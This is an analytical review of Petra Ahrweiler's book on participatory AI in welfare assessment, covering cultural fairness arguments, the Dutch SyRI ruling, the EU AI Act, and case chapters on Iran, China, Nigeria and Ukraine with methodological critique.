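# Participatory Artificial Intelligence in Public Social Services: Petra Ahrweiler's 2025 book on fairness in welfare decisions

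## The book and its argument that fairness depends on context

*Participatory Artificial Intelligence in Public Social Services* is an open access book about the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in welfare decisions. Petra Ahrweiler, a sociologist at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, edited it, and Springer published it in March 2025. The book opens with three conceptual chapters, followed by nine country chapters, on Spain, Estonia, Germany, Iran, India, Nigeria, Ukraine, China and the United States, and a conclusion by Ahrweiler.

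The book's material comes from the research project AI FORA ("Artificial Intelligence for Assessment"). The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, gave the project about €1.5 million, and it ended in December 2024 after three and a half years, according to Mainz University's *How could artificial intelligence be used globally to increase fairness*. Social scientists and computer scientists set out to learn how states decide who receives public services, how they already use AI in those decisions, and what recipients would prefer. The book covers the fieldwork, and a second volume from 2026 covers the computer modelling.

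### Social assessment

Ahrweiler uses the term "social assessment" for deciding who receives a public service, as when a clerk checks a claim for unemployment benefit or a city ranks families for kindergarten places. Welfare services exist to even out people's chances in life. But money and places are scarce, so any rule that gives a service to applicants with certain attributes withholds it from applicants without them. In the first chapter, Ahrweiler and her co-authors Jennifer Abe and Martin Neumann therefore call the practice both discriminatory and anti-discriminatory. No redesign can stop it from preferring some applicants over others, but societies differ in whom they prefer and in the reasons they accept for it.

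Some AI systems in public social services check whether a person qualifies for support today. Others predict whether a person is likely to need help later, or to commit fraud, so that an office can step in early, for instance with training before a job disappears. The three authors are wary of the predictive kind, because a statistical profile that is accurate for a group can be wrong about an individual. Suppose 80 of every 100 workers with a given profile lose their jobs within a year. A forecast of job loss is then wrong for the other 20, and the profile can't identify them. Better forecasts would not end the argument, since even a perfectly accurate calculation can be unfair.

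### How the project chose its countries

Ahrweiler expected culture to shape ideas of fairness, so the team looked for countries that differ as much as possible. They relied mainly on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which places countries by their answers to the World Values Survey. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values. The team used the version from the survey's seventh wave and aimed for at least one country from each cluster on the map.

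They supported the choice with Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions: acceptance of unequal power, avoidance of uncertainty, individualism, "masculinity" (roughly, how much a culture prizes achievement), long-term orientation and indulgence. Hofstede derived the first four from a survey of more than 116,000 IBM employees between 1967 and 1973. The team also wanted the countries to differ in digitisation, form of government and size.

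The team selected Mexico but could not carry out the study there, which left one cluster empty. Iran, Nigeria and Ukraine joined later. Ahrweiler, Abe and Neumann write in a footnote that researchers in those three countries paid for the work themselves, although according to the preface the Volkswagen Foundation funded all of it. A third of the country cases thus came from outside the original funded set. The neat spread of countries over the map probably depended partly on who was willing to take part.

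Such a map is also limited because a country's position is an average. The authors warn against applying it to individuals, a mistake that statisticians call the ecological fallacy. This matters because welfare offices judge individuals. To address the problem, the authors propose a "culture cube", a scheme that Abe and colleagues first built for mental health programmes in California. Researchers use it to describe the observable features of a local project (the programme, the place and the people involved) and then to draw out what people there assume about fairness, which obstacles they meet and what they want to change.

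### The argument for local criteria

The authors argue that no approach to social assessment would be "perceived as fair everywhere", because judgements of what people need and deserve draw on culture, religion and belief. The second chapter, which Ahrweiler wrote with four colleagues, uses Spain, India and China as examples. Most welfare systems look at an applicant's circumstances on the day of the claim, such as age, employment and household, but in Spain a fair assessment takes in the applicant's whole biography. In India, a system of "positive discrimination" balances constitutional rights and caste membership. In China, the social credit system rewards conduct that the state wants and penalises conduct that it does not.

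These examples are unevenly supported. The authors refer readers to the country chapter for Spain but cite nothing for India or China, and the book's China chapter is about a nursing service in Shanghai, not social credit. The India and China examples are better read as descriptions of principles a state might adopt than as findings, though Mainz University listed both among the project's major findings.

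Ideas of fairness also change. The authors mention that European Union countries with seemingly similar values judge asylum claims differently and keep changing their policies. Any description of a society's fairness criteria will therefore go out of date.

A machine learning system finds the pattern that best connects a large number of past cases with the decisions officials made in them, then applies that pattern to new applicants. If officials used to refuse a certain group, the system will repeat those refusals. If parliament has since changed the criteria, the system will still recommend decisions under the old ones, so the reform will have little effect. Some facts that matter today may be missing from the data because nobody thought them worth recording. Ahrweiler and her colleagues compare this to allocating benefits with data from the French Revolution, which everyone would recognize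 as absurd, and they think a shorter time lag is no more acceptable in principle.

This step is sound for systems that learn from earlier decisions but weaker for others. A program that applies written eligibility rules also goes out of date, but an official can read and rewrite the rules. Developers can retrain a learning system on newer cases, although that helps only if people decided those cases under the new criteria. If officials followed the system's advice, the new data would mostly repeat the old pattern.

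AI systems can carry values across borders as well as over time. A state that lacks usable data may buy software trained on another state's records. According to the second chapter, the few suppliers in this field are mostly American and work with data from their own countries. Their software brings the supplier country's ideas about who is needy and who is deserving, and the authors call the result "colonial AI". They anticipate the objection that most societies would train systems on their own past data and so get their own values back. They answer that a society's past values differ from its present ones, so using local data is not enough to solve the problem.

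They conclude that welfare systems need local adaptation, constant updating and a design process that includes the people affected. Refused applicants know about failures that officials and programmers never see, so AI FORA brought them together with officials in workshops at Benedictine monasteries, which it called "Safe Spaces". In the third chapter, Gerhard Kruip, Elisabeth Späth and Albert Sabater support this with the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to people as sources of knowledge. One form occurs when an official believes a claimant less because of prejudice. Another occurs when a society lacks the concepts a claimant would need to explain what happened. Automated assessment could worsen both, since it leaves claimants less room to explain themselves.

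Participation can also go wrong. Ahrweiler and her colleagues warn of "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people and keeps all the power.

### An illustration: two applicants

Two invented applicants, Ana and Marta, are both 54, live alone in rented flats, have been out of work for eight months and have no savings. Both apply for the last place on a programme that pays an allowance during retraining. An office that scores present circumstances gives each, say, 70 points out of 100, and has to draw lots.

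If the office looks at whole lives, as the second chapter describes for Spain, Ana and Marta are no longer tied. Ana worked in one factory for 30 years until it closed. Marta left school at 15, spent most of her thirties and forties caring for her parents, and has never held a job for more than a year. An official who thinks help should go where disadvantage has built up over a lifetime will pick Marta, while one who thinks it should repay long contribution will pick Ana. Moving from status to biography changes which facts count but doesn't settle how to weigh them, so "the Spanish idea of fairness" is a group of ideas that may conflict.

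The example also illustrates the point about exported software. A system that learned from files on present circumstances could not reproduce either official's decision, because the difference between the two women is not in its data. To capture it, an office would have to collect decades of records on work, health and family, which would raise privacy concerns.

### The case for common standards

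The Dutch government met this problem with SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, a system for detecting fraud in benefits, taxes and labour law. The Hague District Court described how it worked in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). Municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax administration and some other bodies could form an alliance and ask the minister of social affairs to link their files, which could include data on people's work, taxes, property, housing and fines. The minister then issued risk reports, each marking a person or company as worth investigating. People could find out about a report on them if they asked, but nobody notified them individually. Between 2008 and 2014, 19 of 21 completed projects singled out particular neighbourhoods.

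Several civil society groups and two private individuals sued the state, and a trade union confederation joined them. The state replied that the law contained enough safeguards. In February 2020 the court ruled against the state and declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires a fair balance between the interests of the community and respect for private life. The court found that the legislation did not strike this balance and that its application was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable".

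This case is awkward for the argument that fairness depends on context. The Dutch legislature had written SyRI into national law in 2014, which would have settled the matter if a society's own rules determined what is fair there. Instead, a court tested the national rules against a standard that many countries share and set them aside. But the ruling has limits. The Netherlands had bound itself to the Convention, and the court objected to the legislation "in its current form", not to fighting fraud as such. It also did not decide who deserves a benefit. Of the book's nine countries, only Spain, Estonia, Germany and Ukraine are parties to the Convention, so claimants in the other five would have to rely on different law.

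Those who favour common standards have another reason to distrust appeals to culture: governments can use them to excuse violations. Wong (2020), in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, explains that a government can claim that the local culture does not value privacy, or that it holds a conflicting value, such as that state intervention is good. Wong still thinks that proponents of a human rights approach to AI have neglected culture and need it for both philosophical and practical reasons. Ahrweiler, Abe and Neumann quote Wong's call for standards that stay "open and responsive to cultural values", but their discussion of the paper omits the warning about excuses, which weakens their case.

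*The Validity of a Cultural Approach to Human Rights*, a 1996 Carnegie Council essay, uses the political theorist Michael Walzer's notion of a minimal universal code. This "thin" core includes freedom from slavery, genocide and arbitrary killing, and governments seldom defend breaches of it on cultural grounds. Culture matters more beyond the core, though even there societies often agree on the rights themselves and differ over which should come first. Most welfare decisions lie outside the core, which supports Ahrweiler's view that fairness depends on context. But a disagreement about which right comes first is milder than one about basic moral values.

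Her own book also contains evidence of common ground. The first chapter reports a survey on predicting criminal risk, in which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2018) identified eight considerations behind people's judgements of fairness. They include whether the information is reliable and relevant, whether it invades privacy, whether the person could have acted differently, and whether using it would disadvantage a minority. Respondents with different backgrounds and values agreed on these considerations, though this is only one survey, and it concerns criminal justice. Kruip, Späth and Sabater go further, arguing that every conception of justice includes a rule against partiality. They give the example of a football referee, who may not punish one team's fouls and overlook the other's.

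The European Union has meanwhile written a common standard for AI. Its AI Act sorts systems by risk, and the high-risk systems listed in Annex III include those that public authorities use to decide whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or whether to reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. These systems will have to meet requirements on risk management, data quality and human oversight.

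They do not have to yet. Ahrweiler and her colleagues, writing in 2024, expected the Act to apply two years after its entry into force. A later amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It moved the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a date that Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also gives. The Act as a whole will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline was last updated in October 2026. Since February 2025, however, the Act has already banned social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, which is close to the practice that Ahrweiler and her colleagues ascribe to China.

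The Act limits how an authority may use AI but leaves the choice between Ana and Marta to national law, so Spain and Estonia can each decide whether lifelong disadvantage should count for more than lifelong contribution. Ahrweiler told Mainz University that a single standardised system for worldwide use would not do. Her view is compatible with common limits, because many different systems can operate under the same ones.

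### What disagreement proves

The argument that fairness depends on context makes two claims that are easily confused. The first is descriptive and holds that people disagree about fair allocation, both across and within societies. The second is normative and holds that each society's own view should govern its welfare system.

If the descriptive claim is true, developers cannot assume that criteria from home will seem fair abroad. A government that imports them risks creating a system its citizens regard as illegitimate, and anyone who appeals to a worldwide consensus on what people deserve is mistaken. But it does not follow that the local view is right, or even that there is a single local view. Ahrweiler herself stresses that societies constantly negotiate these questions. The local view may also be the source of the bias. If officials refused welfare to a minority for decades because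 they shared their neighbours' prejudices, a system faithful to local values would continue to refuse it. Fidelity to context alone therefore cannot achieve the move "from bias to fairness" described in the book's subtitle.

The clearest statement of this point is in the book itself, where Kruip, Späth and Sabater write that nobody can derive norms from empirical data alone. They distinguish recognizing different moralities from moral relativism, which denies that any norm is universal. They find the relativist's position paradoxical because researchers who refrain from judging other cultures usually do so out of a belief that everyone deserves to be taken seriously, which is itself a universal norm. They add that a norm's origin does not determine whether it is valid, so a principle with a European history can still hold elsewhere, and a custom is not just merely because it has a long local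 history.

An argument from disagreement to local control needs a further premise, and the three authors find a candidate in the discourse ethics of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. On this theory, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a free discussion that excludes and coerces nobody. They must all be able to accept the foreseeable consequences of general compliance for everybody's interests, and must prefer them to those of the known alternatives. Habermas defends these conditions by pointing out that anyone who seriously argues against them already relies on them. Kruip and his colleagues concede that real discussions only approximate the ideal, that their results remain fallible, and that the method yields general norms which people then have to apply in further discussions. Scarcity makes agreement harder still, because Ana and Marta want the same place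 and whoever loses must be able to accept the rule while disliking the result.

The premise does support Ahrweiler's practical programme. Rules from a foreign supplier fail the test if the people living under them had no say, and Kruip, Späth and Sabater explicitly rule out the dominance of any one culture, including that of the West. But the test is universal and applies to local majorities as strictly as to foreign companies. If a state made benefits depend on political conduct and most of its citizens approved, someone who holds the normative claim without any limit would have no ground for objecting. Kruip, Späth and Sabater could object that the dissidents who lose their benefits could never have agreed to the rule. Ahrweiler's concern for vulnerable groups needs the same ground, since the people whom a welfare system fails are often people the majority considers undeserving.

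## Iran, China, Nigeria and Ukraine: chapters that report or expect gains from AI

Ahrweiler bases her case for participation on what the people being assessed know about a system. The chapters on Iran, China, Nigeria and Ukraine report or expect gains from AI, but they draw on little input from those people. They also use "AI" loosely. In her concluding chapter, Ahrweiler counts any software that finds patterns in large databases as AI. By this definition, she describes AI as in use for social services in Iran, China and Ukraine, and partially in use in Nigeria.

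### Iran: ranking every household

For decades the Iranian state kept fuel and basic goods cheap for everyone, so the people who consumed most gained most. Since December 2010 the Targeted Subsidies Plan has raised energy prices and paid part of the proceeds to households in cash. Hassan Bashiri's *Social Assessment for the Targeted Subsidies Plan as a Social Service Provision in Iran* (2025) describes how the state decides who gets the money.

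At first the government asked households to declare their income and planned to pay all but the richest 30%. So many households understated their income that parliament gave every registered household the same payment. The Iranian Welfare Database, begun in 2014, made it possible to rank households. It has 221 fields and combines records from the police, the central bank, the tax office, pension funds and other bodies. The police, for example, supply data on car ownership and foreign travel.

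Iran's welfare ministry scores households with a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each fact about a household by a weight and adds up the results. The facts include family size, the value of the household's cars and housing, foreign trips, province, and whether a member is a doctor or a public manager. The ministry then sorts households into ten income groups. People in the lowest three groups each receive 4 million rials a month (about $10), those in the next six receive 3 million, and those in the top group receive nothing. Around 78 million of the country's 85 million people receive a payment.

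In 2020 the Council of Ministers approved the use of AI alone to determine entitlement, though households can contest their classification. The statistical method is old and simple, so a state could publish the formula and let people check it. Bashiri gives neither the weights nor the share of households put in the wrong group, so no figure supports the claim that AI made the assessment more accurate and fairer.

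Bashiri reports savings of 36,000 billion rials over five years, or about $76 million at the 2023 exchange rate, but does not explain how the figure was calculated. At the rates above, the payments cost roughly 255,000 billion rials a month, so five years of savings would cover about four days of payments.

The chapter is inconsistent about poverty. Bashiri writes in the abstract that the plan initially reduced it, but concludes that the plan has not reduced it, citing inflation, sanctions and devaluation. Bashiri also analysed a sample from the database and found that incomes became more unequal between 2017 and 2021. The ministry draws 2% samples, which would be about 1.7 million records for 85 million people, but Bashiri's file had 1,048,576 records, exactly the maximum number of rows in an Excel sheet. Excel may have cut off the rest, in which case the sample might not represent the population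 as the ministry intended.

To measure public opinion, Bashiri put two questions online for a month and shared the link through social networks, and 420 adults answered. Two of the three possible answers on whether AI may decide eligibility were approving, and 87% chose one of them. On trust in the algorithms, 79% chose one of the top two of five answers. The respondents were volunteers with internet access, so the poorest households were probably underrepresented. Bashiri's most important omission is how many respondents received the subsidy or had lost it.

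Ahrweiler nevertheless lists social acceptance as a problem for Iran. She bases this on experiences with vulnerable groups in comparable cases and cites no Iranian evidence, so her claim neither refutes the survey nor relies on it. She and Bashiri both cite the "Woman, Life, Freedom" protests as a warning. According to Bashiri, algorithms were used to identify individuals during the protests, which raises questions about AI in social services and public trust in it.

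The survey covered only household eligibility, so it cannot settle that worry. People may accept a formula that counts their cars and still object to the state keeping police, bank and travel records in one place. Bashiri does not report that anyone used the welfare database against protesters, but officials have already used it for more than subsidies. For example, they used it to give the tax authority a list of 300,000 wealthy households without tax records.

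### China: a virtual nursing home in Shanghai

Wu Qi and Li Hui (2025), in *Assessment for AI in Social Services*, study a "virtual nursing home" in Shanghai's Xinhong Street that brings care to old people in their homes. Sub-district officials choose the participants before the software is used, selecting people over 60 on low incomes and giving priority to those who live alone. Participants receive a wristband and a mattress sensor that track heart rate, breathing and time out of bed, and alert staff when something looks wrong. They can also call for help at any hour and choose two of six home services, such as housekeeping or a haircut. By the end of 2023 the programme had served 719 people, 565 of them at home.

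The social credit system is not part of the study, but it is a keyword of the book's sequel, Ahrweiler and Gilbert's *Participatory modelling and simulation to improve Ai-based Public services* (2026).

Wu and Li call their method difference-in-differences. Suppose the average health score of people in a programme rises by 5 points in a year, while that of similar people outside it rises by 3. Something that affected everybody, perhaps a mild winter, presumably caused 3 points of the rise in both groups, so the method attributes the other 2 to the programme. The estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme.

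Wu and Li write that they matched participants with old people in the same community who did not receive the service. But their results are based on 22 monthly figures from the nursing home, 10 from before the AI system and 12 from after, and they report no figures for a control group.

| Outcome | Average before | Average after | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service efficiency | 0.195 | 0.675 | 0.480 |
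| Physical health | 4.096 | 4.574 | 0.478 |
| "Social acceptance" | 3.965 | 4.078 | 0.113 |

Each reported effect is the second average minus the first, which in the example above would attribute all 5 points to the programme. Despite its name, this is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed in 2022 could explain the result. Wu and Li do not mention that Shanghai spent about two months of that spring under a COVID-19 lockdown.

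The timing of the health gain is another reason for caution. The score averaged 4.39 in the first four months of the study, fell to 3.65 by December 2021, just before the system started, and then rose through 2022. Much of the improvement therefore made up for an earlier loss. The data also come from the company that supplies the devices, the software and the nurses.

The efficiency index combines the number of requests the centre received with the number it handled, so it rises when people call more often. Requests nearly tripled, from about 115 a month in 2021 to 326 a month in 2022, and the centre handled roughly nine in ten of them in both years. It did more work, but without staff numbers it is impossible to tell whether it worked more efficiently.

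The third outcome, "social acceptance", did not improve significantly. Wu and Li define it as how far residents and their families accept the service and are satisfied with it, but one table labels it "mh", presumably for mental health, and they treat it as a sign of mood in their discussion. This makes it a weak basis for any conclusion about mental health. With so few observations, the study could also have missed a small benefit.

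Besides running a regression, Wu and Li interviewed staff and, as a group, three residents. Under the old system, staff visited homes to ask what people needed, and those with good connections or an outgoing manner received more attention. Now staff visit less and respond to calls, so people who ask for help get more of it. Wu and Li think this could make access more equal but fear that people who struggle with technology will lose out. Ahrweiler's summary says only that old people "with more social capital receive more care than others", without saying that this finding concerned the human system. Nobody measured how much care each person received under either system, so both patterns rest on interviewees' impressions.

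Residents worried about their personal data, about charging the devices and about radiation. Staff visits had also given them company, which sensors do not. About a tenth of the calls came from people who were lonely or wanted to test the system. Families above the middle class accepted the service more readily, although the programme gives priority to the poor.

### Nigeria: poverty maps for cash transfers

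Iran's government has hundreds of data fields on its citizens, while Nigeria's has not published the data from its last census, held in 2006. Nigeria's National Cash Transfer Programme, which started in 2016, relies on communities to name their poorest households. The states enter these households in registers, and the programme draws its recipients from the combined register. When the COVID-19 pandemic destroyed the livelihoods of informal workers in the cities, the combined register no longer covered the people who needed help.

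Emmanuel Ejim-Eze (2025) writes in *The Role of AI in Effective Social Protection Delivery* that the government then turned to poverty maps made from satellite images. Researchers make these maps by training a model on images of places where surveyors have measured household wealth. The model learns which image features go with poverty and then estimates wealth in places that nobody has surveyed.

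This is attractive in Nigeria, where population figures are disputed and many people assume that the poor live in the rural north. Ejim-Eze stresses that the urban poor, in the south as well as the north, are just as vulnerable. But a map of poor areas cannot identify a poor household on a rich street, and somebody still has to choose among the people who live in a poor area.

Ejim-Eze reports that the maps improved targeting. The evidence comes from interviews and focus groups with experts on social protection, and from existing literature. The chapter does not give the number of experts or quote any of them. It also does not test the maps, for example by counting the poor households found with them that the register had missed. Two of the works cited for the mapping date from 2015 and 2016, well before the pandemic. Ejim-Eze also cites a study by Stockman and colleagues to support the idea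 that machine learning could identify cash-transfer recipients at risk of dropping out, but according to its title, the study is about patients on HIV treatment.

The chapter's best argument for AI is about corruption. In an assessment in Borno State, in the north-east, people said they believed community leaders chose their own relatives and friends for aid. Ejim-Eze infers that Nigerians may well trust an algorithm more than these leaders and adds that bias is easier to correct in an algorithm than in a politician. Both points are plausible, but the assessment didn't ask people about algorithms. If the government uses a map to choose the area but local leaders still choose the households, the favouritism could continue.

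Better targeting would not fix the programme's other weaknesses. Ejim-Eze notes that the payments are small relative to inflation and family size, that support may last only about three months, and that many poor people have no official identification. Nomadic and fishing communities move with the seasons, so maps of where they live can soon be out of date. Ejim-Eze still wants AI used at every stage of the programme, from enrolment to payment and monitoring, though so far the government has used it only to analyse the register and target recipients.

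### Ukraine: what Diia did and what it does now

Ukraine's economy ministry expects the country to have about 1.7 million veterans after the war. In *Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Assessment of System of Social Integration ...*, Oleksandr Khyzhniak and Jesús M. Siqueiros García (2025) ask what AI could do for these veterans. Their main example is Diia, the state's app and web portal, which they call an AI application without naming any AI function in it.

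Khyzhniak and Siqueiros García describe Ukraine's Diia app, which held 14 digital documents, offered more than 30 electronic services and had over 20 million users. For veterans, Diia added online courses, help with job applications and advice on starting a business. The business advice was a sensible choice, since 63.6% of the respondents in a 2023 survey of veterans and soldiers wanted a business of their own. But they concede that Ukraine did not yet use AI widely in this field.

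The two authors expect much larger gains. A wounded soldier passes from a combat medic to a hospital and on to rehabilitation, collects papers at each stage and needs them all to prove a disability. The authors suggest that AI could find and combine these records. It could also match veterans with services and help to select "veteran's assistants", a new profession with one assistant for every 100 families. But they note that some of the institutions involved keep no electronic records, so the state would have to digitise these files first.

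They also mention using AI to find people who claim benefits illegally, which is what the Netherlands built SyRI to do. As their main safeguard, they call for "a transparent algorithm and control system", but they give no details of either.

None of the evidence tests these ideas. Khyzhniak and Siqueiros García draw on opinion polls by other organisations, including that survey of 1,247 veterans and serving soldiers and telephone polls of 1,000 citizens. The share of citizens who thought the state was meeting its obligations to veterans fell from 69% in August 2022 to 33% in September 2023, but the chapter reports no poll question about AI in services for veterans. The project's workshop, in November 2022, brought together 24 refugees and no veterans. The chapter's claim that "it has been proved" that the use of AI in this work should be a controlled process is a reasonable opinion, but this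 evidence does not prove it.

Diia has since gained a real AI function, an assistant called Diia.AI. The digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced the assistant for the web portal on 1 September 2025, as Frolova reported in *Ukraine Launches World's First AI Assistant for Government Services via Diia*. It runs on Google's Gemini model and answers questions about more than 200 public services, according to Digital State UA's *World's first national AI assistant?*. It can also carry out some requests. In an example from the OECD's *Diia.AI* (2026), a user types that they need an income certificate and receives it in their personal account.

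On 14 May 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation announced that the assistant was also available in the mobile app, with three services at first, as Korabelov.info reported in *The state is switching to AI mode* (2026). Users can pay traffic fines and get residency certificates, according to the ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile*. Personal data stay within Diia's secure systems and do not enter the general Gemini model, according to EGAP's *Diia.AI on smartphones*.

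Most people seem to use the assistant for information. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026), it had more than 200,000 users by March 2026 and had issued over 6,000 certificates, or about three for every hundred users. Providing information and issuing certificates are simpler tasks than the ones Khyzhniak and Siqueiros García had in mind. An income certificate may help a veteran apply for support, but issuing one is not social assessment in Ahrweiler's sense, because it does not involve deciding who deserves help.

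## Whether the evidence supports the argument, and how the book was received

Ahrweiler's argument holds only if culture shapes what people find fair in welfare decisions and the people affected can improve the systems that assess them. In her concluding chapter, she reviews how well the project's evidence supports both claims. She coordinated the project and calls the review subjective and a "project-internal self-assessment", but she reports several results that went against her expectations.

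### Does national culture explain what people find fair?

To test the influence of culture, the team built two "serious games", in which researchers record players' choices as data. The team used Hofstede's country scores to predict how people from a given country would play.

In the Corona Game, players lived through a pandemic while moving between a home, an office, a supermarket, a bank, a school, a lounge and a town hall. They could catch the virus in public places, but they needed money and happiness to survive. The researchers linked the choices at most locations to values. At the bank, players could put money into stock funds, vaccine research or their own protection, or give it to infected people, and the researchers interpreted these choices as more or less individualist. At the town hall, players could vote to change the rules, for instance by introducing income tax and health care.

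Groups in Spain and Germany played this game. Ahrweiler reports that the Spanish players focused on inclusion and communication, while the Germans focused on efficiency, discipline and coordination. She takes this as confirmation of Hofstede's scores, but she gives no figures for the choices at the bank or the town hall. Efficiency and communication are also not among Hofstede's six dimensions, so it is unclear which scores the players confirmed.

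The Unemployment Game came closer to the book's subject. Each player received an identity card listing age, gender, education, family status and area of residence, and had a good job, a bad job or no job. At a job agency, either a human or an algorithm assessed the players, who did not know the algorithm's rules at the start. After each round they went "home" to discuss the day and write a diary. They could propose disclosing or changing the algorithm, but a proposal needed a majority in a secret vote. Players also had to donate 50 credits to change the algorithm for one round, or 100 to change it permanently.

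Twelve Chinese students at Irish universities played the game at a workshop in Ireland. Because China scores high on acceptance of unequal power, the team expected them to tolerate inequality, leave the algorithm alone and pay no special attention to vulnerable groups. Because China scores low on individualism, the team also expected them to reject selfish strategies and always put the system first. Neither set of predictions was correct. The students were very alert to bias by gender, ethnicity and area of residence, and they looked for remedies together. They were most willing to accept unequal treatment based on education, and Ahrweiler suspects this is because they were all students.

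Spanish, Ukrainian and German groups played too, and some of the expected differences appeared. Ahrweiler concludes that both games roughly confirmed "not much more than well-known country stereotypes".

That seems right, though the failed predictions are weak evidence as well. The game gave players a biased algorithm and a way to change it, which encouraged them to try, and the credits were play money. People who choose to study abroad may also differ from those who stay. And a few exceptions are enough to refute a prediction that players will *always* put the system first.

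Ahrweiler argues that this kind of research needs no representative sample, because every member of a society carries its cultural "footprint" whatever their personal preferences. By that reasoning, the twelve students should have shown the Chinese footprint, so their behaviour counts against the predictions. If she is wrong about sampling, the Spanish and German groups can't confirm the predictions either. A better test would have several groups play in each country and check whether groups from the same country resemble each other more than they resemble groups from elsewhere.

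The games also come close to the ecological fallacy, since they apply country averages to a handful of players. Suppose people in one country score an average of 60 out of 100 for accepting inequality and people in another average 50, with scores in both normally distributed and a standard deviation of 20. A random person from the first country would still score lower than a random person from the second about 36% of the time. A real difference between the countries would therefore be a poor guide to the views of any one claimant, or of a dozen students.

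The book addresses this problem with the culture cube, which describes a local project instead of scoring a nation. For the virtual nursing home in Shanghai, the observable part would be the sensors, the neighbourhood, and the residents, staff and supplier. The underlying assumptions, obstacles and wishes would include how much residents value visits, their worries about data, and what they would like the service to become.

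This avoids the fallacy, but it can't show how much culture matters. A researcher who looks for cultural assumptions in every project will find some each time. The chapter authors were also told to focus on cultural values, on the assumption that these are important. Ahrweiler's conclusion that context "proved everywhere to be key" to understanding how states allocate services partly reflects those instructions.

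The case studies are better evidence for the influence of local context than for that of national culture. Municipalities in Catalonia reached different decisions with the same assessment tool, and German federal states differed in the protection they gave refugees. National culture can't easily explain differences within one country, but staffing, local politics and the habits of particular offices could.

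### Do the workshops improve the systems?

The project held nine Safe Spaces workshops at four Benedictine monasteries: three at Nütschau in Germany, two at Montserrat in Spain, two at Shantivanam in India and two at Kylemore Abbey in Ireland. One of the Kylemore workshops was with Ukrainian refugees and the other was with the Chinese students. Ahrweiler and her colleagues wanted places that local people trusted and that belonged to none of the parties. They thought a university might intimidate people with little schooling, and that a welfare office would be the worst choice because that is where people miss out on support.

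Besides providing rooms, the monasteries could help recruit participants because they knew the people concerned. Nütschau gives church asylum, and Shantivanam gives food to the poor. Participants included refugees with unclear legal status and women from very poor backgrounds who belonged to low castes or to none, all of whom are hard to reach through an ordinary survey. The Chinese students are a less convincing case, since Ahrweiler counts them as vulnerable only because they were young people studying abroad.

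The workshops brought out information that official documents lack. Refugees in Germany, for example, felt that officials judged them on their religion, their family at home and their personal charisma. The researchers did not check this against the views of the decision-makers. It is therefore evidence of how the procedure feels to applicants and a reason to investigate, but it does not establish how officials decide. At Kylemore, Ukrainian refugees explained how they used the Diia app and suggested improvements, while policymakers and the app's developers took part online. Ahrweiler doesn't say what the refugees suggested or whether the developers acted on it.

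After most workshops the team handed out a questionnaire. Nearly everyone said the venue felt like a safe space, and nobody found it too religious. Ahrweiler acknowledges that the results are not representative, and she summarises the majority answers without giving numbers. People who dislike monasteries were probably less likely to come, particularly as many participants came through the monasteries' own networks. The questions were mainly about the venue, so the answers can show that people felt comfortable there, but not that they spoke more freely than they would have in a village hall or that the workshops improved an AI system.

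The book draws on a review of participatory AI by Birhane and colleagues (2022), who warn that colonial projects often used a show of participation to claim legitimacy. They suspect that participation in AI may likewise serve mainly to refine industry's products. Ahrweiler accepts this warning about "participation washing" and concludes that participants must see their input make a difference.

There is little evidence so far that the project meets that standard. Ahrweiler names no agency that changed an AI system because of a workshop. Her closest example is Estonia, where the team shared its results with the management of the Unemployment Insurance Fund. She says this enabled the fund to improve how it implements its AI tool for assessing unemployed people, but she doesn't say what it improved. There was also no Safe Spaces workshop in Estonia, and the researchers there interviewed the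 fund's consultants but left its clients, the people being assessed, for later work. She also lists policy workshops, including one in Kerala, one in Washington, and one planned in Nigeria.

Part of the difficulty was getting access to officials. Collaboration went well mainly with public authorities in Spain and Estonia, who already trusted the researchers. In other countries, policymakers had little time and wanted quick, useful results. Their involvement matters because agencies decide whether to act on what claimants say in workshops.

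*Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) provides better evidence that somebody should ask claimants. Its three studies surveyed a total of 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 987 Americans compared a public servant who takes eight weeks to decide a claim with an AI program that is one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejects 5 to 30% more claims. They marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI).

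On average, respondents accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. Claimants, about a fifth of the sample, were less favourable to AI than non-claimants were under all 36 combinations of speed and error, by an average of 5.9 points. The gap is modest, but a survey of the general public would mostly hide it. If a fifth of the population are claimants, the overall average is only 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points from the claimants' average.

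Dong and colleagues also asked people to predict the other group's answers. Their British study had roughly equal numbers of Universal Credit claimants and non-claimants, and the researchers paid participants for accurate predictions. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 4.2 points. Claimants' predictions about non-claimants were off by 0.9 points, which is not statistically significant. Knowing a claimant, having claimed another benefit in the past or expecting to claim one soon made no detectable difference to non-claimants' error. Telling people that they could appeal to a human didn't significantly change their preferences.

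In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants gave fairly similar weight to errors, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. An agency that advertises faster decisions may therefore overestimate how much claimants value speed.

These results support Ahrweiler's claim that officials can't simply imagine what claimants want. They don't show that claimants need to help design the software, since a questionnaire was enough to find out their preferences. Workshops are more useful where researchers don't yet know what to ask, as with the refugees' impression that charisma counted. For example, RAND researchers who began work for AI FORA's American case asked respondents whether they had ever sued or been sued (Treyger et al., 2023), but not whether they had ever felt discriminated against when applying for benefits,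 an omission Ahrweiler regrets.

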